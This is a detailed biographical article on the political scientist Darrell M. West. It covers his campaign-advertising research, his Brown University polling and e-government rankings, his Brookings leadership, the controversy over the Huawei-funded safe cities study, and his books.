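# Darrell M. West: his career and books, from Brown University to the Brookings Institution

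## Education, elections research and the Taubman Center at Brown, 1976–2008

Darrell M. West (born 1954) is an American political scientist and a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, D.C., where he writes about artificial intelligence, robotics and the future of work. He also co-edits TechTank, the Brookings blog and podcast on technology policy. His current Brookings staff page, *Darrell M. West*, lists vice president and director of Governance Studies among his past positions. Before joining Brookings, he spent 26 years at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island.

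Brookings, which dates from 1916, is a think tank, an organisation that researches public policy and tries to inform the people who make it. Brookings describes its research as nonpartisan, though student reporters at Brown called it liberal in The Brown Daily Herald's *U. looking in-house for West's replacement* (spring 2008). A senior fellow holds a senior research post and need not manage anything, so West could stop running a program and keep the title. An endowed chair is a post funded by a donation, usually named after the donor, that continues after its holder leaves. West was the John Hazen White Professor of Public Policy and Political Science at Brown from 2000 to 2008. By 2014 the political scientist James Morone held a John Hazen White professorship, according to Brown University (2014).

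### Training

West earned an A.B. in political science, with honors, from Miami University of Ohio in 1976, then an M.A. (1978) and a Ph.D. (1981) from Indiana University. He spent 1980–81 as a research fellow at Brookings, and he told The Brown Daily Herald in 2008 that the institution had got his career "off to a really terrific start".

West appears to have joined Brown in 1982 or 1983. In 2008 he counted 26 years at Brown, which points to 1982, but according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Taubman Center founder dies at 71* (2006), Brown hired him in 1983. His early books were about campaigns and Congress. The first two on Reading Length's online book list, *Darrell M. West*, are *Making Campaigns Count* (1984), about the 1980 election, and *Congress and Economic Policymaking* (1987).

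### *Air Wars*: counting what campaign ads contain

West's *Air Wars* (1993), which has gone through at least seven editions, covers television advertising in American campaigns from 1952 to 1992. In it, West asks how much ads influence viewers and whether they are good for democracy. Earlier researchers had mostly studied one election at a time, so nobody could be sure that a result from 1972 would hold in 1988.

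West used content analysis to study the ads, with coders recording and counting set features of each one. Sampling was difficult because no full collection of ads existed, and a random draw gives an obscure spot the same weight as one debated nationwide. West therefore built two samples. The first consisted of 324 "prominent" ads from 1952 to 1992. For the elections through 1988, he used the spots that the historian Kathleen Jamieson had singled out in a history of presidential advertising, and for 1992 he used tapes of the CBS Evening News. The second sample was a random draw of 150 "typical" presidential spots from 1972 to 1992. Coders recorded each ad's party, campaign stage, subject and tone, and reviewers agreed on about 85 percent of the codes. An ad counted as negative if it challenged an opponent's policies or personal qualities, or made unflattering comments about the opponent's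 record.

The main finding about tone is that prominent ads became much more negative, though not in a straight line.

| Election | Prominent ads in sample | Negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1952 | 16 | 25% |
| 1956 | 8 | 38% |
| 1960 | 16 | 12% |
| 1964 | 26 | 50% |
| 1968 | 16 | 69% |
| 1972 | 39 | about a third |
| 1976 | 36 | about a third |
| 1980 | 62 | 60% |
| 1984 | 23 | 74% |
| 1988 | 29 | 83% |
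| 1992 | 53 | 66% |

West traced the first jump to 1964, when Lyndon Johnson's campaign painted Barry Goldwater as an extremist and won, which taught other campaigns that attacks could work. He attributed the lull of the 1970s to a backlash against the harsh ads of the 1960s and then to Watergate, which made any attack look like a dirty trick, though that memory had faded by 1980.

The early percentages rest on very few ads. The 12 percent for 1960 is two ads out of sixteen, and the 38 percent for 1956 is three out of eight. It is also unclear what "prominent" measures, since an ad got onto the list partly by attracting attention. In 1988 and 1992, typical ads (60 and 44 percent negative) were much less often negative than prominent ones. In 1972 and 1976, about half of the typical ads were negative, compared with a third of the prominent ones. So the long rise looks real, but the dip in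 the 1970s may partly reflect which ads people remembered.

A less expected result was that ads about specific policies were more often negative than ads about personal qualities. Among prominent ads, 86 percent of those that made specific statements on foreign policy were negative, as were 67 percent of those on specific domestic policy, but only 45 percent of those about personal qualities. West's example is George H. W. Bush's "Revolving Door" ad of 1988, which was emotional and notorious but made definite claims about Michael Dukakis's record as governor of Massachusetts, including his veto of mandatory sentences for drug dealers. West's explanation is that a campaign needs a concrete reason to attack, reporters will demand evidence for it, and voters tolerate attacks on policy more readily than attacks on character. He still warned that attack ads are often inaccurate or deceptive, and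 that they may work best on inattentive voters.

The influence of ads was harder to measure than their content. When CBS News and the New York Times asked voters after the 1988 election, 80 percent of those who remembered seeing ads said the ads had not affected them. West thought this answer close to worthless, because few people will admit that a commercial swayed them. He instead measured influence indirectly, using twenty surveys from elections between 1972 and 1992. Respondents fell on a four-point scale that typically ran from seeing no ads to paying them close attention. West then tested whether heavier viewers held different views of the candidates and the country's problems, after allowing for party, ideology, education, political interest and general media use.

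People who notice a candidate's ads may already differ from people who don't, in ways that no survey question picks up. West granted that an experiment handles this problem better, but nobody can now run one on the voters of 1972. He checked his results for that year with a second measure of exposure, based on logs of which programs people had watched, and it gave much the same results as asking them what they remembered. In the models with the strongest ad effects, the effects also remained when he controlled for the voter's preferred candidate.

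West concluded that much of the influence of ads on votes is indirect. Ads shape what people think of a candidate's image and chances of winning, and which problems people consider most important. They can also change the standards by which voters judge candidates. "Priming" is the usual word for making a standard such as character count for more. West coined "defusing" for making it count for less, which is what a candidate who is weak on that standard wants.

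West used the same method to study the 2008 primaries in Brookings' *A Report on the 2008 Presidential Nomination Ads* (2008). He found that 61 percent of the prominent Democratic ads were negative, compared with an average of 31 percent since 1972, as were 43 percent of the Republican ones, compared with an average of 36 percent. Other researchers tracked ads on a much larger scale, first at the Wisconsin Advertising Project, which ran from 1998 to 2008, and then at its successor at Wesleyan University. The Wesleyan data come from a commercial monitoring firm, and *Negative, Angry, and Ubiquitous*, a study of the 2012 campaign, uses them to compare how often each side's ads aired. West's sample of prominent ads cannot be used for that comparison because it counts each ad once, however often it ran. For 2008, he took his spending figures from the Wisconsin project and used his own sample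 to measure tone.

### *Crosstalk*: four cities in 1992

While finishing *Air Wars*, West worked with Marion Just, Ann Crigler, Dean Alger, Timothy Cook and Montague Kern on a study of the 1992 presidential race between Bush, Bill Clinton and Ross Perot. The University of Chicago Press published their book, *Crosstalk* (1996), which Brookings spells *Cross Talk*. Audrey Haynes (1997) reviewed it in the *American Political Science Review*.

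Unlike *Air Wars*, which covers forty years, this study covers one campaign in four places: Los Angeles, Boston, Winston-Salem in North Carolina, and Fargo/Moorhead on the border of North Dakota and Minnesota. The team examined political ads, news coverage, talk shows and "ad watches", news items in which journalists check a commercial's claims. They compared the communities to see how differences in the available information affected residents, and tracked how voters' impressions of the candidates developed over the campaign.

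*Crosstalk* concluded that campaigns matter, that citizens take an active part in them, and that voters' judgments of a candidate's character are the central factor in their decision. The last finding fits a little awkwardly with *Air Wars*, which reported that only 21 percent of the appeals in the prominent 1992 ads West studied concerned personal qualities, fewer than in 1976 or 1980. Both findings can be true, because voters can judge a candidate's character from an ad about taxes, and West had already pointed out that candidates discuss issues partly to look competent. *Crosstalk* won the American Political Science Association's Doris Graber award for books on political communication.

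### The Taubman Center and its polls

The A. Alfred Taubman Center for Public Policy and American Institutions opened at Brown in 1984. Its first director, Thomas Anton, was a federalism scholar whom Brown had recruited from the University of Michigan to lead a new undergraduate concentration, or major, in public policy. By 2006 more than 600 students had graduated from the concentration, among them Bobby Jindal, then a congressman from Louisiana. Anton retired in 2000 and West became the second director. A notice in *People in Political Science* announced the directorship and the White chair together, and listed West's research interests as campaign finance, the history of mass media and television advertising in elections. As director, he also began surveying government websites.

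The center's most public activity was polling, which West was already running. John Hazen White Sr., president of the Rhode Island company Taco, Inc., and his wife, Happy White, had endowed a public opinion laboratory at the center by 1993. West thanked them in the preface to *Air Wars* for giving "at a time of great crisis within the state". He probably meant Rhode Island's banking crisis, which is named in the title of a volume of poll results the laboratory published in 1994.

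The laboratory polled random samples of Rhode Islanders, usually several hundred at a time, about much more than elections. In February 1994, Brown University researchers asked 489 registered voters about a proposed shopping mall in downtown Providence. If private investors paid for all of it, 75 percent were in favor. If it needed some public money, support fell to 26 percent, and 92 percent wanted a referendum. When the pollsters described a specific plan, in which the city would borrow $47.25 million for a parking garage and repay it from the mall's property taxes, support rose to 34 percent. Nearly half of the sample had not heard much about the project. The answers show a strong dislike of public subsidy but little settled opinion on the mall. Two months later the laboratory surveyed 304 state, city and school employees, and 21 percent said they had personally witnessed unethical conduct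 in government.

The researchers asked some questions repeatedly. In 1992 they began an index of consumer sentiment for the state, using five questions modelled on the University of Michigan's national index. It ranged from 68.3 to 82.7 over the next four years, according to Brown University's *R.I. voters prefer Reed to Mayer, favor Kennedy and Weygand* (1996). Other surveys covered current events. In one from 2003 or 2004, listed with Brown University's *Rhode Island State Survey, June 2004* (2004), more than two-thirds of 432 Providence adults were not worried about a terrorist attack harming them or their families in the next year.

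West's election polls drew the most press attention. In September 2006 he surveyed 578 likely voters and found the Democrat Sheldon Whitehouse at 40 percent and the sitting Republican senator, Lincoln Chafee, at 39, with 21 percent undecided. Brown University's *Chafee and Whitehouse in Dead Heat; Carcieri Leads Fogarty* (2006) gave a margin of error of four points, so the poll could not show who was ahead in the race, which Whitehouse went on to win.

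West's poll of February 2008, a few months before he left, put Hillary Clinton ahead of Barack Obama by 36 to 28 percent among 474 likely voters in the Democratic primary. Brown University's *Clinton Leads Obama* (2008) reasonably called this a slim lead. The stated margin of error of five points applies to each candidate's share, but the margin on the gap between them is about seven points by the usual formula, and 27 percent of the sample had picked the "uncommitted" line on the ballot. The survey also asked all 739 registered voters how the state should close its budget deficit. Only 22 percent would accept a general rise in the income tax, but 61 percent backed a rise for high earners and 71 percent backed a two-year limit on welfare.

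The Taubman Center's budget rose from $400,000 to $1.5 million during West's eight years in charge, according to Brookings' 2008 announcement of his appointment. West told The Brown Daily Herald that the center had also raised $10 million for its endowment over the same period, and that the money had helped to pay for faculty chairs, internships and general support. A university invests its endowment and spends part of the return. At a payout of 5 percent, a common rate, $10 million would provide about $500,000 a year, so the new endowment could explain some of the budget increase but hardly all of it.

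Under West, the center also added more than two dozen courses and increased the number of faculty working on public policy. These claims and the two sums came from West himself and his new employer, who both had reason to think well of his record. The Brown Daily Herald's *Orr to head Taubman public policy center* (2008) later repeated the $10 million figure and the claim about courses without giving a source.

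### Leaving Brown

West announced in April 2008 that he would join Brookings on July 1 as vice president and director of Governance Studies. He had not been looking for a job, but Brookings approached him, and he told The Brown Daily Herald that "they made me an offer I couldn't refuse". The job would let him take part in high-level discussion of American policy. A new president would take office in January 2009, and West told the newspaper that he saw a chance to join the national debate "at a major turning point".

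His departure left Brown too little time for a full outside search, so the university chose a successor from its own faculty. Marion Orr, a specialist in urban politics who had worked with West on the polls, took over the center on the day West started in Washington. West went on advising some of his doctoral students by e-mail.

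## Measuring government on the internet: the e-government studies

West began moving from elections to technology in the summer of 2000, around the time he took over the Taubman Center. The commercial web was growing fast, and he wanted to know whether government was keeping up, as Galts reported in *Digital Democracy* (2000). He and four students spent the summer going through state and federal agency websites, and West concluded, "It's chaos out there."

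E-government, the delivery of public information and services over the internet, was a new subject for West, but he studied it with content analysis, the method he had used on campaign ads in *Air Wars*. He also surveyed 88 chief information officers, the officials in charge of government computing. Of the 35 who answered, 86 percent said e-government had improved service delivery. But the students found that 78 percent of the 1,813 sites they examined had no service that a citizen could complete online. West's *Assessing E-Government* (2000) reports both figures, and the gap between them is a good argument for looking at the sites instead of relying on the people who run them.

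### The surveys and their scoring

The state and federal survey ran every year from 2000 to 2008. In 2001 West added a survey of the 70 largest American cities, which initially covered 1,506 sites (Brown University, 2001). That year he also surveyed 2,288 national government sites in 196 countries for the research company WMRC (Brown University, 2001). The second global survey covered nearly 1,200 sites, about half as many as the first, while the city survey had grown to 1,873 sites by its fourth year, according to Brown University's *E-Government in Denver and San Diego Ranks Among Nation’s Best* (2004).

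Students did the coding, usually in June and July. In 2000 they checked each site for 27 features, including a phone number, publications, databases, a privacy policy, foreign-language translation, advertising and a search function. West did not count a service if people had to print a form and mail it back. The most common service that first year was ordering a publication, which 57 sites offered, while only 29 let people file taxes.

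The first ranking used twelve of the features. A site got 8.4 points for each, for a maximum of roughly 100. The Internal Revenue Service had eleven of the twelve and scored 92, while the White House had five and scored 42. West scored each state by averaging the scores of its sites. Texas came first with 51, and Rhode Island, Brown's home state, came last with 29.

By 2006 West was using a different formula. Each site got four points for each of 18 features, for a maximum of 72, plus one point for each online service, up to 28. Three of the 18 features were the absence of advertisements, of user fees and of "premium fees" (charges for entering a section of the site).

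Two countries near the bottom of the table in West's *Global E-Government, 2006* (2006) show how this worked. The country profiles record no publications, databases, policies or services for Kiribati, and no advertising either. Chad's record shows online services and advertising but almost nothing else. Their published scores, 12.0 and 9.0, break down like this:

| | Kiribati | Chad |
| --- | --- | --- |
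| No user fees | 4 | 4 |
| No premium fees | 4 | 4 |
| No advertising | 4 | 0 |
| Online services | 0 | 1 |
| The other 15 features | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 9 |

Kiribati therefore scored higher than Chad, although its web presence met only the checklist items for having no ads and no fees. Chad received one point for a working online service but lost four for carrying advertising. An audio clip counted as much as four services. At the other end of the scale, South Korea's government portal offered more than 500 services, but the site could receive at most 28 points for them.

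### What changed between 2000 and 2008

American governments put far more online over these years. The percentages below are from West's *State and Federal Electronic Government in the United States, 2008* (2008).

| Share of state and federal sites with | 2000 | 2002 | 2003 | 2005 | 2008 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one complete online service | 22% | 23% | 44% | 73% | 89% |
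| Three or more services | 2% | 7% | 21% | 54% | 67% |
| A privacy policy | 7% | 43% | 54% | 69% | 73% |
| Foreign-language access | 4% | 7% | 13% | 18% | 40% |

Online services were less common in other countries at first. Brown University's *Fourth Annual Global e-Government Study* (2004) reported that the share of national government sites with an online service rose from 8 percent in 2001 to 21 percent in 2004. Brookings' *Improving Technology Utilization in Electronic Government around the World, 2008* (2008) put the share at 50 percent in 2008, up from 28 percent the year before, but such a large one-year jump calls for some caution.

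West also tried to explain why some states did better than others. In 2000 he tested seven state characteristics with a regression, a statistical model that estimates the separate effect of each factor. Only two had a statistically significant effect: states with more people scored higher, and states with more self-described liberals scored lower. West attributed the effect of size to economies of scale, since a website costs much the same to build however many people use it. Later results fit this explanation less well. Delaware, one of the smallest states, ranked second from the bottom in 2000 but first in both 2007 and 2008.

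### The *Public Administration Review* article

In a 2004 article in *Public Administration Review*, "E-Government and the Transformation of Service Delivery and Citizen Attitudes", West asked whether going online had changed how government serves people and what people think of government.

The article sets out four stages of e-government. At the "billboard" stage, an agency only posts information. It then puts some services online, and later combines them in a portal where people can complete whole transactions. At the last stage, "interactive democracy", websites also help citizens reach officials and hold them to account. Most of the sites in the early surveys were still at the billboard stage.

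West studied the contents of government websites over three years, budget data and a national opinion survey. He used the website data to check whether agencies were moving from posting information to delivering services, and the survey to test whether people who used e-government had different attitudes to government.

West concluded that e-government had fallen short of its potential to transform service delivery or public trust, but he found that it might make government more responsive and strengthen people's belief that government is effective. These findings are consistent because people can believe government is effective without trusting it.

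The article's verdict on services was fair for the period it covered. The share of state and federal sites with a complete service barely changed between 2000 and 2002, rising from 22 to 23 percent. But it nearly doubled in the summer of 2003, after West's data ended and before the article appeared. Even so, an agency whose site has one online form is far from transformed.

The result on attitudes has the same weakness as the voter surveys in *Air Wars*, because people who already think government works well may be more willing to use its websites. West's team had tested responsiveness in 2000 by e-mailing state and federal offices to ask when they were open. Ninety-one percent replied, and 73 percent did so within a day. These rates are impressive, but the question was about as easy as any a government office could be asked.

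In 2014 *Public Administration Review* included the article in its list of 75 influential articles from the journal's history.

### *Digital Government*

West's book *Digital Government* (Princeton University Press, 2005) covers a wider range of topics, including bureaucrats' attitudes and the needs of disabled people and non-native speakers. West argues that e-government fits models of limited change better than models of transformation.

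West took the case for rapid change seriously, since a website is open all day, lets people look for what they need without going through a hierarchy, and allows two-way communication. But he expected change to be gradual, mostly for political and financial reasons. Agencies guard their independence, so it is hard to get them to share a portal or even a page design. Building a site costs money now, while any savings come later. Interest groups compete for the same budget, and officials and citizens have habits that a new website does not change. West was still making this argument in the 2008 global survey, writing that e-government "is not radically transforming the public sector".

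West's surveys measured what agencies put on their websites, but his claim of gradual change was about how agencies work. The rise from 22 to 89 percent in eight years therefore does not necessarily contradict him. An agency can let people renew a license online without changing how the office behind it works, and the surveys could not show whether that was happening. The American Political Science Association gave the book its Don K. Price award for the best book on technology.

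### Criticism of the rankings

Several other organisations were ranking governments' websites by then, and the rankings had critics. According to *Review of Bannister (2004)* (2005), Frank Bannister of Trinity College, Dublin, called many of their measures "facile or superficial", including the number of online services. He wanted more attention to "deep e-government", the use of technology in the core work of administration, almost none of which is visible to a coder looking at a public website.

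In a chapter of the United Nations' *E-Participation and E-Government*, Richard Heeks, who studies technology in developing countries, described four things one can measure as e-government develops: whether a country is ready for it, what is available, whether people use it, and what effect it has. West's surveys measured availability. Heeks charted 64 benchmarking studies by their main focus. Most of those from 2001 focused on availability or readiness, but seven of the eight from 2005 focused on impact. He also noted that West did not state in his 2005 report whom it was for, as the United Nations did in its own.

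*Benchmarking e-government* raises another objection, that rankings of this kind do not separate static websites from interactive portals. It compares West's index with several variations, using 582 government sites from 53 African countries. The objection is a little too strong for West's index, which did give points for services, but the index's weights support it. Under the 2006 formula, a site where nobody could complete a transaction could still score 56 from its other features, and only South Korea's sites averaged more than that.

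Readers can also infer little about a government from a high score. In 2006 North Korea scored 32.0 and Denmark 31.8. North Korea's published percentages are all 0 or 100, which suggests the coders had only one site to look at, while Denmark's fit an average over fourteen. A country with one well-equipped site could therefore outscore a country with many ordinary ones. In *Towards Synthetic and Balanced Digital Government Benchmarking*, Durkiewicz and Janowski later warned that measuring digital progress apart from the quality of governance supports the "dangerous idea" that digitalization can make up for poor government.

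The rankings were also unstable. Brown University's *Taiwan, South Korea, Canada outpace United States in online services* (2002) placed South Korea among the top three countries. South Korea was 86th in 2005 and first in 2006, according to Brown University (2006), with its score rising from 26.2 to 60.3 in a year. A change in which sites the students examined, or in how they coded them, is a more plausible explanation than a collapse and recovery of the government's websites. Among American states, Maryland fell from 7th to 48th between 2007 and 2008, and Alabama rose from 45th to 8th.

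*Air Wars* gives a rate of agreement between coders, but the methodology notes in West's 2000, 2006 and 2008 website reports do not, though it would have been useful. In the state and federal surveys, the share of sites with databases fell from 87 percent in 2004 to 67 percent in 2005, then rose to 82 percent in 2006, which looks more like a change in coding than a change in the sites. The 2008 state ranking mistakenly lists Indiana twice, at 9th and 43rd, and omits Idaho, so the 43rd-place entry is probably Idaho's. Brookings labelled the 2008 report a draft that had not gone through formal review.

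Such errors matter more if officials act on the results, and some did pay attention to rankings. Albuquerque publicised its second place in West's 2001 city survey in *Albuquerque Website Ranked 2nd Best Municipal Website in Nation*. The clearest evidence that rankings affected policy concerns the United Nations' rankings, not West's. A former adviser to Mexico's government told a UN meeting that Mexican policy makers had set out to raise the country's rank by concentrating on the part of the index that measured websites. An official from Namibia said that competition between countries had sometimes led to wasteful projects.

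West's approach still has considerable strengths. His coders applied one checklist to every site and verified what agencies said they offered. In 2008 they found many sites that claimed to have online services but only hosted forms to print, fill out and mail. Counting is also a sensible way to find out whether something exists. A count of privacy policies cannot show whether agencies follow them, but it was informative in 2000, when 93 percent of sites had no policy. Heeks himself cautioned that governments outside the industrialized world might still be dealing with the earlier stages, where availability is useful to know.

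The national totals are also more reliable than the ranks. A few miscoded sites can move a state with 30 sites far up or down the rankings, but they barely change a national percentage based on 1,500 sites. The larger sample doesn't help when the test itself changes. In 2008 West replaced the software that checked whether disabled people could use a site. The share of state sites that passed fell from 46 to 19 percent, though he reported "some progress in disability access."

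## Leading Governance Studies and founding the Center for Technology Innovation

On July 1, 2008, West became director of Governance Studies, the Brookings research program on political institutions, elections and how government works. He replaced Pietro Nivola, who had directed the program since 2004 and stayed on as the Douglas Dillon Senior Fellow. Government had been one of Brookings' main subjects since the 1950s or 1960s, when its president, Robert Calkins, reorganized research around economics, government and foreign policy.

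In Brookings' announcement of the appointment, Strobe Talbott, the president who hired West, named four tasks for the program: address political polarization, fix troubled electoral systems, promote reform in Congress and find ways to make public debate more civil. West knew these subjects from his research on elections. The list did not include technology, although West had also surveyed government websites.

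He kept working on technology anyway. *Brookings Reports by Darrell M. West*, a list on West's own website, starts in September 2009 with a paper on what consumers want from mobile communications. By April 2010, he had also written papers on "customer-driven medicine" and on saving money through cloud computing. He therefore already had technology research under way when Brookings set up a technology center that summer with him as director.

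### The Center for Technology Innovation

Brookings announced the Center for Technology Innovation (CTI) on June 25, 2010, with West as founding director (Brookings, 2010). The center was part of the Governance Studies program, which West also ran. It drew on other senior fellows in the program and on innovation projects elsewhere at Brookings. Talbott had made "growth through innovation" an institution-wide priority and expected the center to take a leading part.

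CTI's purpose was to produce research that would influence public debate and policy. It would follow developments in technology, work out which practices helped innovation, and spread them. Brookings named six groups of subjects to begin with:

- digital infrastructure and investment in broadband
- governance and innovation in the public sector
- privacy, cybersecurity and legal issues
- digital media and social networking
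- health information technology
- virtual education

Four of the six matched research interests that Brookings listed for West in the same announcement. The other two were privacy and security, and education. West also wrote about education in 2011 and 2012, publishing papers on personalized learning, what schools could do with large amounts of data, and whether blogs and video games improve education.

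His main interest in CTI's early years was the mobile phone. Ten of his Brookings reports from 2009 to 2015 have "mobile" in their titles, and none of his later ones do. The ten reports cover subjects including health care, education, entrepreneurship, poverty and disaster relief. From 2014 to 2017, he also published several studies in both English and Chinese that compared China with the United States or other countries on mobile health, driverless cars and transportation.

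The center later started the TechTank blog. Lawfare's *Welcome TechTank* listed West, Cameron Kerry and Walter Valdivia as its first contributors. Early posts covered wireless technology, digital trade with Europe and technology transfer, according to Brookings' *TechTank Blog Launches*. In Brookings' *Announcing TechTank*, West wrote that technology could bring "transformative change in society" and that government policies could strengthen or stifle its benefits. He is more hopeful here than in *Digital Government*, though the two views are compatible if government is what slows technology down.

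Nicol Turner Lee joined CTI as a fellow while West was director. Her best-known research until then was the first national study of broadband adoption among minorities, which the Federal Communications Commission cited in its National Broadband Plan, according to Brookings' *Center for Technology Innovation welcomes Dr. Nicol Turner-Lee*. Brookings' *About the Center for Technology Innovation* gives 2010 as the founding year and names Turner Lee as the current director. She and West have since written together about data centers, including a January 2026 paper on agreements between developers and the communities where they build.

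### The safe cities paper and Huawei's money

A think tank that studies technology companies while taking their donations has a conflict of interest. In West's case, the conflict became public over a paper about policing.

In October 2017 CTI published a study of how 17 cities, from New York to Abuja, used digital technology for public safety. West and Bernstein (2017), in *Benefits and Best Practices of Safe City Innovation*, rated each city on a 120-point scale. Dan Bernstein was a science policy fellow at another research organisation, the IDA Science and Technology Policy Institute. The method resembled West's website rankings, with 24 indicators in six groups:

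| Group | What the indicators cover |
| --- | --- |
| Vision | An official goal of innovation, management commitment, financial priorities, a planning board |
| Digital infrastructure | Internet access, mobile technology, wi-fi, a safe city web platform |
| Effectiveness | Perceptions of crime, perceptions of safety, homicide rate, crime rate |
| Safety features | Mobile policing, police body cameras, video surveillance, emergency alerts |
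| Data analytics | Data centers, open data, predictive analytics, use of data for social and economic goals |
| Community engagement | Consultation, feedback from citizens, public-private partnerships, an outreach budget |

Singapore, Copenhagen and London came out on top. Abuja, Cairo, Kuwait City and Astana trailed.

Only the four effectiveness indicators concern crime or how safe people feel. Most of the others record what a city has bought, built, planned or promised. A city could therefore raise its rating by installing cameras and predictive software without becoming any safer. West's e-government index had a similar weakness, but the consequences are more serious here because video surveillance can do more harm than a website without a search box.

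West and Bernstein recommended investment in digital infrastructure, integrated command centers, body cameras and data analytics. They said balancing privacy and public safety was crucial, but they also listed privacy concerns and public resistance among the "implementation challenges" that cities faced, along with poor funding and a lack of technical expertise. Residents may have good reasons to object to being filmed, and treating their objections as an obstacle more or less assumes the technology is valuable.

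Some of the evidence in the executive summary is also irrelevant to whether a mayor should buy a command center. West and Bernstein cited a finding from RAND, a research organisation, that a police force 10 percent larger reduces homicide by 9 percent and robbery by 6 percent, which is a reason to hire more officers.

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, paid for the study. It also sells "safe city" systems to governments. *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, called Huawei's claims for these systems unsubstantiated and called for researchers to evaluate their effects objectively. A study funded by the seller was poorly placed to provide that evaluation, however honest the researchers were.

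Huawei also used the paper for publicity, presenting the ratings in November 2017 at its Asia Pacific Innovation Day in Kuala Lumpur, one of the 17 cities. Huawei's *Brookings Institution releases report ranking global cities on public safety innovation* (2017) quotes West on the barriers cities face and the need for leaders to overcome them. It also quotes Amy Lin, a senior vice president at Huawei, who hoped the report would "strongly urge governments and local city authorities to invest in public safety" and offered the company's products to help. The press release does not mention that Huawei had funded the research.

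The dispute began a year later, in December 2018, with a Washington Post article by Isaac Stone Fish. The Post reported that Brookings had received $300,000 between 2016 and 2018 from FutureWei Technologies, an American subsidiary of Huawei, according to *Brookings Institution*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a website critical of the think tank. The profile also says that the October 2017 report praised Huawei's technology. The report's executive summary does not name any Huawei product, but it recommends the kinds of systems the company sells. In a January 2019 essay on the independence of think tanks, the Japanese journalist Yoichi Funabashi wrote that Brookings was "under scrutiny" for six-figure gifts from a company that many people considered a security threat (Funabashi 2019). He compared this with the pressure on other Washington think tanks to stop taking Saudi money after the murder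 of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi.

Brookings had disclosed the funding, though a reader could easily miss it. *Benefits and best practices of safe city innovation* thanks Huawei near the front, in the same paragraph that affirms Brookings' commitment to independence. The web page introducing the paper has only a general line about a "diverse array of funders". In its list of contributors for July 2016 to June 2017, Brookings named the donor as FutureWei Technologies, in the $250,000 to $499,999 band, and the name "Huawei" does not appear.

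The same list puts Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Intel one band lower, at $100,000 to $249,999. So FutureWei gave Brookings more that year than any of these four American companies, all of which had an interest in technology policy.

The Post's figure falls within FutureWei's band, so Brookings may have received the whole $300,000 in that one year. Neither Huawei nor FutureWei appears in the next two lists, Brookings (2018) and Brookings (2019). The second covers July to December 2018. The first is labelled July 2017 to December 2018, which cannot be right for a fiscal year that ended in June. It probably covers only July to December 2017. If so, a gift in the spring of 2018 would not appear in either list.

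Brookings says that donors do not influence its research. According to its page on foreign funding, it accepts gifts only from donors who do not try to shape recommendations in advance, and it does not take money from the Chinese government. Huawei is a company, so that rule does not settle the question of Huawei's funding. Brookings also promises in its *Donor Guidelines* that a report will name any specific funder who made it possible, and the safe cities paper did so.

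There is no evidence here that Huawei changed a rating or a recommendation. The better criticism is that the company could expect to benefit without changing anything, because a study of "best practices" in safe city technology was likely to recommend buying such technology.

### After the vice presidency

West had given up the vice presidency by May 2024. By then Camille Busette was interim vice president and director of Governance Studies, according to Brookings' *Leadership*. She had previously led the institution's Race, Prosperity, and Inclusion Initiative. She later became full vice president, but Brookings' *Camille Busette* now lists her as a former vice president.

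West still led Governance Studies in 2019 or later. His biography at Cato Unbound, an online magazine, lists him as vice president and includes a book from that year. He therefore led the program for more than ten years but fewer than sixteen. The biography is one of several that still give his old title.

His current Brookings page lists him as a senior fellow in the Center for Technology Innovation, which is part of Governance Studies, and he is also affiliated with the Center for Effective Public Management. He holds the Douglas Dillon Chair in Governmental Studies, is co-editor-in-chief of TechTank, and directs the John Hazen White Manufacturing Initiative. He also lists advisory boards at Miami University and Indiana University, where he studied. He still publishes, and the Center for Technology Innovation's page shows a piece by him dated December 4, 2026.

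The manufacturing initiative shares its name with West's former chair at Brown. John Hazen White Jr. gave Brookings between $25,000 and $49,999 in the year to June 2017, and between $500,000 and $999,999 in the period covered by the next donor list. Brookings did not tie either gift to the initiative. West published *Global Manufacturing Scorecard* in July 2018, and in July 2025 he published a paper on what counts as success in manufacturing.

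The other name from West's time at Brown among the donors is A. Alfred Taubman, after whom the university named its public policy center. The list for the year to June 2017 puts his giving at $500,000 to $999,999. It also includes West, in the lowest band, for gifts of up to $4,999.

### Books on technology, immigration, wealth and democracy

West had written 15 books when Brookings hired him and 24 by the time of his Cato Unbound biography. The increase matches the nine books that Brookings lists for 2009 to 2019, which he wrote while running a research program. He has since published three more. Two of the books from his Brookings years, *The Future of Work* (2018) and *Turning Point* (2020), are about artificial intelligence and work, and the rest fall into a few groups.

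The first group of books grew out of the same interests as CTI. *Digital Medicine* (2009) is about health care in the internet era, and *The Next Wave* (2011) is about using digital technology for social and political innovation. *Digital Schools* (2012) examines how technology can change education. *Going Mobile* (2015), which examines how wireless technology can change everyday life, came out just as West's run of papers on mobile phones was ending.

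*Brain Gain* (2010) is about rethinking American immigration policy. Its title reverses "brain drain", the loss of a country's educated people to other countries. The book won a Foreword Review book of the year award for political science. West also wrote shorter pieces on immigration for Brookings, including one in January 2011 about creating a brain gain for employers. *Worker Shortages at Time of High Unemployment*, from April 2013, cited worker shortages as a reason for immigration reform.

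*Billionaires* (2014), subtitled *Reflections on the Upper Crust*, won a silver award from Foreword in the same category. It was a delicate subject for an executive at an institution that relies on rich donors. David Rubenstein, a founder of the private equity firm Carlyle, gave Brookings at least $1 million in the year to June 2017 and at least $2 million in the period covered by the next donor list. West has continued to write about great fortunes, asking in January 2024 whether America should have trillionaires and in April 2025 whether billionaires can buy elections.

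Three of West's books deal with political conflict, a subject close to the tasks that Talbott set in 2008. *Megachange* (2016) covers economic disruption, political upheaval and social strife in the 21st century. *Divided Politics, Divided Nation* (2019) is about polarization. West published a companion essay that March on his "personal journey" through a polarized America. *Power Politics* (2022) covers Donald Trump and what its subtitle calls "the Assault on American Democracy".

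By this point West was openly taking positions on contested questions. In October 2019 he called for abolishing the Electoral College, the body that formally elects the president. In 2022 he argued that federalism had become risky for American democracy and that Trump was not the only threat to it. Brookings attributes the views in each publication to the author alone, which leaves its scholars free to take such positions.

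*Lies That Kill* (2024), which West wrote with his Brookings colleague Elaine Kamarck, is a citizen's guide to disinformation. The two had earlier worked together on *Dirty Tricks in the Digital Age*, a 2019 study of cybersecurity and election interference. In 2017 West wrote about how to combat fake news, and in July 2023 he argued against turning disinformation into a constitutional right.

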